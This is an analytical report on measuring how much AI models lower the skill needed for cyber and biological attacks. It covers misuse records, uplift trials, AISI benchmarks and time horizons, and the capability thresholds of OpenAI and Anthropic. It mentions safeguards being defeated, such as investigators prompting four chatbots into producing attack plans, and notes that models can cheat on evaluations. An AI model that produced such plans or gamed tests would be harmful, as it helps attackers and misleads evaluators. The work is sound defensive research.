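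Selection also makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. The activist got into a third of the organisations on the target list, but nobody knows how many other activists tried something similar and failed. A well-documented case can show that someone at a given level of skill succeeded once, but not how likely others at that level are to succeed.

Skill is also hard to judge from transcripts. A transcript may make a beginner who repeats technical terms learned from the model look competent, and an expert who types a short, lazy request look unskilled. The ratings depend partly on whether an attacker uses custom-made tools, which Claude can write for a beginner. Errors like these usually make correlations look weaker than they are. If only half of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences in skill, the published correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of about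 0.4. Skill would then explain twice as much of the variation in risk as the published figure implies, though still only a modest part.

Anthropic is also assessing its own product. It has a reason to emphasise dramatic cases, which show how capable its models are and support its argument for restricting the most powerful ones to approved users, but it also has a reason to play down harm that it failed to prevent. Outsiders can't easily check its judgements without the transcripts. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied them, so this is not independent confirmation. Microsoft published its own account of a method that Anthropic, in the September report, attributes to a Russian espionage group. That account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but not Anthropic's estimate of how much the model contributed.

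People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no company record of their use, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that fairly simple devices can run these models. Some of the people Anthropic caught also did part of their work on other models. A Chinese developer of electronic warfare software ran a private model alongside Claude, and a service for biologists used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

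The missing users may well include many of the least skilled. Someone who can't get past a company's safeguards has a strong reason to use a model without them, if they can get it running. If so, a company that improves its safeguards could see fewer novices in its records while the number of capable novices in the world goes up.

### Evidence from outside the company

Interviews with attackers avoid some of these problems. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026, in *Lawfare*) draws on interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. The group reportedly uses it in combat as well as in everyday work. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, but they can describe misuse that no company noticed. Because Boko Haram had plenty of experience of violence before it used AI, their accounts support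 the pattern in most of Anthropic's cases, in which people who are already capable add AI to what they do.

Juelich also describes tests by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress. In November 2026, the office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This is stronger evidence that safeguards can fail than that novices can carry out attacks, because the investigators were not attackers and did not try to carry out the plans.

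In a survey of more than 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, respondents nevertheless saw lower barriers for less skilled people and states as the main threat (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). About 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. None of Anthropic's five biology cases involves less skilled people, but the cases do little to refute the survey, because the company designed its biology filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and five selected cases could easily miss a rare but dangerous beginner.

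The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Juelich co-wrote, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for hacking or for a biological or chemical weapon. Stephen Casper, another co-author, defines a major attack in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first one to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

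Casper's prediction concerns one part of attackers' skill, the ability to get past safeguards. If he is right, the first major attacker will not need much of it. An attack using a well-protected closed model would count against him, and would suggest that the attacker had that skill or had obtained a method from someone who did. But almost any model will look poorly protected after someone has used it to kill 50 people, so the prediction would be easier to test if it set a standard in advance, such as the number of hours experts need to defeat the safeguards. Even then, it could come true whether the attacker was a novice or a trained virologist.

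## Estimating how fast the floor falls

To estimate how fast the expertise floor is falling, researchers need success rates for people at several skill levels, using at least two models. Records of misuse show that particular attackers succeeded, but don't give these rates. RAND's retest comes closest to providing them, but its participants used only the older models. An invented example shows what complete data might look like and how much the estimate depends on p, the success rate that defines the floor.

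### A floor worked out from two curves

Suppose researchers score operators' skill, k, from 0 to 10, and the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for outcomes that either happen or don't. On such a curve, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of success) rise in a straight line with skill:

old model: log-odds = −6 + 0.8k

new model: log-odds = −3 + 0.6k

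The first number in each formula is the log-odds of success for a person with no skill, and the second is how much each extra point of skill adds to the log-odds. Each point multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 with the old model and 1.8 with the new one, so skill matters somewhat less with the new model. The new model also helps everyone on the scale.

| Skill | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
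| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 14% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% |
| 6 | 23% | 65% |
| 8 | 60% | 86% |
| 10 | 88% | 95% |

The floor is the k at which the log-odds reach the value for p. When p is 0.5, success and failure are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero and the floor is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 with the old model and 3 / 0.6 = 5 with the new one. When p is 0.1, the log-odds are about −2.2, and the floor is 4.8 with the old model and 1.3 with the new one.

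| p | Floor, old model | Floor, new model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Above 10 | 8.7 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Depending on p, the same two curves can therefore show that the skill needed for the task fell from near-professional to middling, or from middling to almost none. A study that uses p = 0.5 and another that uses p = 0.1 can report different speeds for the fall from the same data. A very low p can also hide later improvement. At p = 0.01, the floor has already reached zero, so it would stay there even if beginners' success rate rose from 5% to 90%.

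The number of tries matters as much as p. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. In the example, a person with no skill has a 4.7% chance per try with the new model, and so a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Allowing 20 tries therefore lowers the floor at p = 0.5 from 5 to 0 with the new model, and from 7.5 to about 3.3 with the old one.

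Twenty hacking attempts can be cheap. Thesis9 puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest Zero Energy run at about $50, so 20 runs at that price would cost about $1,000, and an operator could start them all at once.

But tries are often not independent. Suppose the average success rate is 5% because one operator in 20 has found an approach that always works, while the other 19 keep using one that never does. Giving each operator 20 tries would then leave the success rate at 5%. More tries also help little when a model gives a beginner the same wrong advice every time, or when a hacker's first failure alerts the target's owner. Researchers should therefore let operators repeat the task and count how many eventually succeed, instead of extrapolating from single tries.

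### How many people a trial needs

In the Active Site laboratory trial, 6.6% of the group without AI finished the core tasks. To plan a trial that could detect a doubling of that rate, a statistician would use roughly this formula for the number of people in each group:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132. The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a gain 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real doubling four times out of five. The formula gives about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6.2 million, for one model and one level of skill.

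Groups this large are necessary only because successes are rare and the gain is small. By the same formula, a rise from 6.6% to 50% would be detectable with about ten people per group, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. A small trial can confirm that the floor at p = 0.5 has reached novices, but it will probably miss the smaller, earlier gains that would have given a warning.

Researchers could instead recruit people across the whole range of skill and fit a curve to the results. In the invented example, with 100 people per model spread evenly from 0 to 10, the fall at p = 0.5 would be 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. At p = 0.1, the fall would be 3.4 points, with a margin of about 2. Comparing two groups of novices would be much less informative for the same 200 participants. However, the calculation assumes that the curve is logistic, and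 it treats skill as a single score.

Models also change during the months that either design takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* objects to relying on human trials because nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers, and no trial can measure a model that doesn't exist yet. So most estimates of the speed of change come from substitutes that leave out the human operator.

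### Running the same tasks on every new model

The simplest substitute is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators run on each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving newer models old questions from the cloning task. Such tests take days instead of months, and software can make them more efficient. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing power where the result is still uncertain.

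Tests of agents working alone measure operator skill only indirectly. If an agent succeeds often enough, the floor for that task is the skill needed to start the agent, but a failure doesn't show how much skill an operator would need to rescue it. A series of these tests can show when the floor reaches that minimum, but it provides little information about how fast the floor fell before then.

A benchmark can also stop being useful quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company regarded those tests as "totally saturated". When every model scores close to 100%, the scores can't show which is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives an example from April 2026. Many of the benchmarks first used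 to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap became clear only after researchers released harder tests.

Leaked tasks cause the opposite error by raising scores without any gain in skill at unfamiliar targets. If a solution is on the internet, a new model may have seen it in training or may find it during the test. Keeping tasks secret helps, but it stops outsiders from checking them. Evaluators also need to read transcripts to catch cheating.

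The floor can also rise for some tasks while it falls for most, and an average can hide this. In footnotes to its work on computing budgets, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### The difficulty at which a model starts to fail

A single average also depends on how many easy tasks the evaluators happened to include. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method that avoids this problem. Evaluators sort tasks into levels of difficulty, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100% and drops towards zero as the tasks get harder. Evaluators choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and take the difficulty at which the curve crosses it as the model's capability level.

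Irregular's method is nearly the reverse of measuring the expertise floor. It gives the model no human help and measures how hard a task the model can complete, whereas measuring the floor means fixing the task and finding how skilled the operator must be. Both results depend on a chosen success rate, for the same reason.

Irregular's own 2026 results show how much that choice matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested two OpenAI models on 226 challenges, which Irregular had grouped by predicted difficulty. The challenges used real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the models had to find real ones.

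| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Yet with a threshold of 10%, the method would give them the same capability level, because both models' success rates fall below 10% between Hard and Elite. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-6 Astra falls below it between Easy and Medium, while GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't reach it even on Easy challenges. With a threshold of 35%, GPT-6 Astra's curve crosses the threshold three times, because the model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

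A curve that rises with difficulty suggests that the predictions of difficulty were partly wrong, at least for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were almost flat across the first three levels, so what the labels measured had little to do with why it failed. This is a bigger problem for estimating operator skill, which also requires showing, for example, that a Hard challenge needs five years of experience. The published results don't connect the levels to any measure of human training.

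### The AI Security Institute's task ladder

AISI does label its tasks that way. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), its set has 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year of experience), practitioner, and expert (typically more than ten years).

AISI reported in December 2025 that models had progressed from completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to completing expert-level tasks in 2025. These dates reflect first successes more than reliable performance. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. They had therefore reached the apprentice rung by early 2024 if p is set at 0.1, but not until 2025 if p is set at 0.5.

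Models improved faster on expert tasks. No model could complete these before April 2025, and a year later AISI measured a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview. Other accounts of AISI's tests give 68.6% for the same model, and Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from larger token budgets on the harder tasks. In AISI's published charts, models had up to 2.5 million tokens per task at the two lower difficulty levels and up to 50 million at the two upper ones.

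An expert-level score on the ladder means that the model can do an expert's work. The operator may need far less skill than that, so the ladder does not measure the floor directly. When a model solves expert tasks 73% of the time by itself, the floor for those tasks at p = 0.5 is probably the skill needed to run the agent. But the tasks test one ability at a time, in self-contained setups. A real attack combines many such tasks, and the operator may still need experience to order them and notice when something has gone wrong.

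The institute has no comparable ladder for laboratory work, but it has tested whether leading models help people without a scientific background write procedures for recovering a virus. Participants who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence of uplift on a written task, but we can't locate the floor from an odds ratio without knowing the success rates. If 5% of the internet group succeeded, about 20% of the AI group would have, but if 30% did, the AI group's rate would be about 67%. The floor at p = 0.5 would have reached non-experts only in the second case.

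### Time horizons and their doubling

A four-rung ladder is too coarse to measure how fast the floor falls, so AISI also tracks time horizons, its measure of the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete reliably. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines reliable as an 80% success rate. The evaluators estimate how long each task would take a human expert, fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. The evaluators then fit an exponential trend to the time horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

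In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. In the spring, AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend.

The drop from 8 months to 4.7 partly reflects the different periods the two estimates cover. The later one starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer, whereas the earlier one drew on models going back to 2023. The starting date makes a similar difference in a separate study by the research company Lyptus. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus tested tasks with ten professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also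 calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data. The methods are similar and could share a bias, but the agreement between the results makes it unlikely that AISI's choice of tasks explains the rapid growth.

The estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single one is left out. It is much more sensitive to the token budget. AISI capped its runs at 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones. The cap made little difference to older agents, which got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. According to AISI, this changed around November 2025, and recent models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The cap therefore holds back the new models, especially on long tasks, which need the most tokens.

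AISI re-estimated the trend in July 2026 for models from the previous year and found it about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower budget, they double about every 2.9 months at the higher one. Over a year, horizons would grow about threefold at the November rate, sixfold at the February rate and seventeenfold if they doubled every 2.9 months.

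An estimate of when the floor will fall is close to meaningless unless it states how much computing the operator can use. For an attack that would take an expert 16 hours, the same models give very different forecasts under the two budgets. With the smaller budget, the July horizon was about two hours, so reaching 16 would take three more doublings, or 14 months at the February rate and two years at the November rate. With the larger budget, the horizon was already about 14 hours, and the steeper trend would reach 16 in two or three weeks.

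Long horizons are also the least certain. In the spring, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably extends the curve beyond the data. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had attempted them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the cap. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of all the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

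The time a task takes also doesn't show how much skill it requires, since a tedious task can take an expert a day but require little training, while a ten-minute trick may depend on years of experience. Digital Today mentions a task that takes an expert about 12 hours and took GPT-5.5 just over ten minutes, so a task's difficulty can differ greatly between humans and models. A horizon also describes an agent working without help. We can use it to estimate when an operator will no longer need to contribute anything, but not to determine whether, six months earlier, the task needed a professional or a student who had taken one course.

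Smooth trends can also hide sudden changes on particular targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra solved it reliably. For anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards, the skill needed for that network fell to almost nothing. The average trend would not have predicted the timing of this drop. People who depend on downloadable models still have to wait for one that can do the same, but for less than the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

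### From benchmark scores to numbers of attackers

Time horizons don't measure how many people will attack or how often. The research organisation SaferAI tries to account for both with nine models of cybercrime, which turn benchmark scores into estimates of yearly damage. The attackers range in skill from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable state agencies (OC5). In one scenario hobbyists send fraudulent emails, in another a middle-ranking gang demands ransom from small companies, and in a third a state steals secrets.

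For each scenario, the researchers first used crime statistics and case studies to estimate the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage in a world without useful AI. To get the chance of success, they split an attack into steps, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it, and multiplied the steps' probabilities together. An attack with five steps that each work 60% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time, and if AI raises each step to 80%, it succeeds about 33% of the time.

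SaferAI next used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. It ranked the tasks by difficulty and gave experts a selection. For each selected task, the experts assumed that attackers had an AI that could solve it and every easier one, then estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, with a range for each. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges and combined them into a distribution of total damage. Anyone can then enter a new model's benchmark score to get a new estimate.

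The link between the score and the number of attackers rests on the judgement of a few experts, not on any experiment. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They covered only the small-company ransomware scenario, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them in each of two rounds. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

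For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts, and one human reviewed its answers. On the scenario that both the humans and the simulated experts had assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times theirs. A lower floor should affect risk mainly through the number of attackers, so the simulated experts differed most from the humans on the kind of estimate that matters most here. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 had reduced the risk, which SaferAI attributes partly to the narrow ranges they gave.

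The scenarios are also poorly suited to estimating how fast the floor falls. Each one fixes the attacker's level, so it can show gangs at OC3 making more attacks, but not hobbyists at OC1 starting to make attacks that used to take a gang. SaferAI recognises this problem. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant's control systems, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero, so someone has to estimate the new number directly. The researchers paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let the same attackers attack larger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for infrastructure.

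This estimate also saturates. Once a model solves all the tasks on both benchmarks, the estimate stays at its maximum however much later models improve. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a 2026 discussion by people working on the method, says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. Some experts had objected that a task had little to do with the step they were supposed to estimate. The team is adding practice networks and transcript analysis.

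Applying the method to biology would mean relying even more on opinion. Hacking experts can consult decades of records of flaws and break-ins, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that there is no such database of biological attacks, so panels would have to reason about events that have never happened. They might misjudge the risk, as virologists did when they overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the Active Site trial. SaferAI's approach can still help two people who disagree about total risk find out whether they differ on the number of attackers or on one step of the attack, and then look for evidence on that point.

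### A template for repeatable measurements

The substitutes can fill the gaps between trials with people, but they can't replace those trials. Evaluators could run fixed tasks on every new model and repeat a human trial less often, to check what operators at each skill level can do with a model that gets a given score. This works only if the trials are comparable, and many published trials omit details needed to repeat them.

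The template below covers the conditions in the definition of the floor and the weaknesses described above. The example is invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The goal, the conditions and what counts as success | Retrieve a marked file from a practice network with a security team watching |
| Operators | How many at each level, and tests of their knowledge of the field, skill with AI and technical ability | 40 novices, 40 computing students, 40 security professionals |
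| Required success rate | p, chosen in advance, and the floor at a second value | 50%, and also 10% |
| Model | Name, exact version and dates of use | Model B, March version |
| Scaffold | Product, version and tools | Standard coding agent, no added hacking tools |
| Safeguards | On or off, and how often they intervened | Off |
| Limits | Time, money, tokens and number of tries | 8 hours, $100, 50 million tokens, 3 tries |
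| Help | Training, advice and prepared prompts | One hour of training with the agent |
| Baseline | What the comparison group could use, and its results | Internet without AI; no novice succeeded |
| Results | Success at every level with its uncertainty, after one try and after all tries | After 3 tries: novices 30% (18–45%), students 55% (40–69%), professionals 85% (71–93%) |
| Checks | Leaked answers, cheating, and tasks that everyone or no one solved | Two false successes found and removed |
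| Comparison over time | The previous model, tested again with new participants | Novices with Model A: 5% |

The exact version matters because a model can change without a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It was also the first to complete AISI's other practice network, Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the increase from three to six, but if a report gave only the model's name, readers would not know there were two versions to compare.

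Retesting the previous model costs more than anything except recruitment, and it is the step researchers are most likely to drop. Without it, they can't tell whether success rates rose because the model improved or because users became more skilled. If people had become better at using AI during the year, novices with Model A might now succeed 20% of the time instead of 5%, and most of the apparent improvement would come from the users' skill. The old model should also run in the same scaffold as the new one. Researchers may need to plan the retest early, because a company can withdraw an old model before the next trial begins.

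In the example, the best estimate of the floor at p = 50% is the level of computing students, but the floor could also be at the level of the professionals, because the students' range extends down to 40%. At p = 10%, the floor is at the novices' level with Model B. It was probably higher with Model A, though two successes among 40 novices would leave that uncertain too.

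## Safety policies that set thresholds by operator skill

AI companies rarely have measurements as complete as the template requires, but their safety policies already depend on judgements about operator skill. Under these policies, if a model can help a certain kind of person do a certain kind of harm, the company must have certain safeguards in place. This condition is a capability threshold. For biological weapons, the threshold amounts to a loosely worded claim about the expertise floor or uplift, and sometimes both.

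### The people the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, a model creates a threat with no ready precedent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, makes a similar distinction between known and novel chemical and biological weapons.

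| Threshold | Operator | Help that counts | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Enough to create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science or engineering degree | Significant help in getting and using a potentially catastrophic weapon | None stated | At least the protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 |
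| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no operator at all | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineering a biological threat without human intervention | None stated | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | Replacing a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds | The best AI models of 2023 | The same protections across more uses, and advice to policymakers |

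The "novice" in OpenAI's High threshold knows more than many of the novices in trials. Zhang and colleagues gave biology questions to people who had studied English or philosophy, so if those people failed, it would not show that a model is below the threshold. The biologists in Anthropic's trials had doctorate-level training, far more than either lower threshold requires. The Active Site participants were mostly undergraduates, many of them in the sciences, and are probably the closest match.

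None of the four thresholds gives a required success rate, a time limit or a number of tries. About 5% of the Active Site participants with AI completed the core tasks, and the policies' wording would let readers call that either meaningful help for novices or failure.

OpenAI defines its hacking thresholds without reference to an operator's training. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The operator of a Critical model therefore needs almost no expertise, and evaluators can test for this threshold by running an agent without a human operator. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking.

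Anthropic has also changed its wording several times. In May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's report on its new safeguards set the lower threshold at significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it joins the steps with "and" instead of "or", so the model must help people both get a weapon and use it. On a literal reading, a model that helps people only to get a weapon could have met the old threshold but not the new one.

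The upper threshold has changed more. In March 2025, it concerned state programmes with moderate resources. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, says that by that model's release the threshold covered significant help to attackers such as expert-backed teams, with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the weapon only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model has to stand in for a world-leading specialist instead of just helping. Anthropic therefore judged Mythos Preview and later models against different criteria.

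### The choice of baseline

OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, but most trials use today's internet without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends the internet baseline on the grounds that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

Suppose people with basic training succeed at a task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with today's internet, 20% with last year's public models and 24% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 22, 19 or 4 percentage points, depending on which of the first three is the baseline. The expertise floor is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the 24% success rate with the new model.

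A company that compared each model only with the previous one could release ten in a row that each added four points and never see a large gain. Comparing every model with a baseline from a fixed year prevents this, but that baseline becomes harder to test against as time passes. Researchers could limit a control group's searches to pages from before 2022, but participants would still know what they have since learned from AI.

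It is also unclear whether the "tools" of 2021 include laboratory equipment. Anthropic notes that DNA synthesis has become cheaper and that standard kits have made materials easier to get. If a company compared people using AI and modern kits with people using only the tools of 2021, it would attribute some of the kits' effect to the model.

For difficult laboratory work, it may not matter much whether the baseline is the tools of 2021 or today's internet. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks. Even if nobody could have finished them with 2021 tools, switching to that baseline would add only 6.6 percentage points to the measured uplift. The choice matters more for easier tasks such as cell culture, which 55% of the internet group completed.

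Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons allows some AI help, but probably not much, since the RAND and OpenAI trials of that period found no significant uplift from the models they tested.

A company can also use its rivals' current models as the baseline. If people can already download a model that raises their success rate to 24%, another model with the same ability adds little danger. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Its policy requires approval from its board and from the trust that oversees the company when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This requirement seems justified, because if every company reasoned this way, each could call its own contribution negligible while the total risk kept rising.

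### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines tighter security with filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and questions whether the tests supported the decision.

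In tests of the model alone, Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks that stand in for weapons work. The evidence about operators came mainly from the planning trials. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Those who had Claude without its safeguards, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors.

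By contrast, a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024 found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. This is only partly reassuring, because if people can do basic laboratory work with the internet alone, the model adds little, but the work already takes little skill.

Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but in its current policy it promises to maintain or improve on them.

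The kind of attacker Anthropic had in mind also affected its choice of safeguards. In the same month, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from people with basic training comes from many of them getting unrestricted access. It thought a published method for defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument works if the thief keeps the model private, but it is much weaker if the thief posts the model online, where anyone could use it.

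### OpenAI's High and Critical decisions

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the High level, which o3 had not yet reached. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make weapons, but said it was unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It began putting safeguards in place while it was still investing in laboratory trials with novices. The next month, it treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as High in biology.

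One of OpenAI's safeguards depends directly on operator skill. When members of the public ask about work that could be either useful or dangerous, OpenAI trains its models to give general insights that an expert can use, but to leave out the detailed steps and troubleshooting that a novice would need. This should make it harder for beginners to do something dangerous without hindering legitimate researchers much. It does much less to stop a malicious expert, who can fill in the missing steps.

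In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came out the next day and gives no scores. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

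OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did not announce a general halt. Its framework calls for one when a model is Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic had responded to similar doubt about Opus 4 by applying the whole ASL-3 package. A company that "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold may therefore apply all or only some of the safeguards for that threshold, and outsiders need to check which.

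The Critical threshold is hard to rule out partly because it is so broad. GPT-6 Astra failed all of Irregular's Elite challenges, but that does not establish that the model was well below Critical. The challenges may not resemble the most important systems, and better elicitation might have produced a few successes.

### Showing a threshold is crossed and ruling it out

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Without that case, the company had to act, even if there was no proof that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance and a safety margin measured in computing power. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

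The two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same trial. Suppose a company's threshold is crossed if at least 5% of science graduates can complete some task with its model, and the company tests 59 graduates. If none succeed, it can fairly confidently rule out a true rate of 5%, because at that rate all 59 would fail less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 = 0.048). It needs at least seven successes to show with similar confidence that the rate is above 5%. With one to six successes, the trial can't establish whether the rate is above or below 5%.

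If the true success rate is 10%, twice the threshold, a company that waits for proof that the rate exceeds the threshold will fail to act 62% of the time. A company that acts unless it can rule out a rate as high as the threshold will almost always act. But if the true rate is 1%, this more cautious company will impose unnecessary safeguards 45% of the time. A larger trial reduces both errors, but ruling out a 1% success rate would take a trial of 299 people in which nobody succeeds.

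The case for caution is that missing a dangerous model could contribute to thousands of deaths, whereas an unneeded filter mostly inconveniences researchers, though the inconvenience can be considerable. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, aiming to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused work, such as virology, that could also be used to make a weapon. A company can therefore narrow the safeguards tied to a threshold while still assuming that a model may have crossed it.

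Tests are also more likely to miss an ability than to falsely detect one. The AI news site gentic.news argues that companies are biased towards finding thresholds "not crossed" because abilities are hard to measure, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. It also points out that Anthropic introduced protections for both of its weapons thresholds with Mythos 5, though the company judged that the model had met only the lower one.

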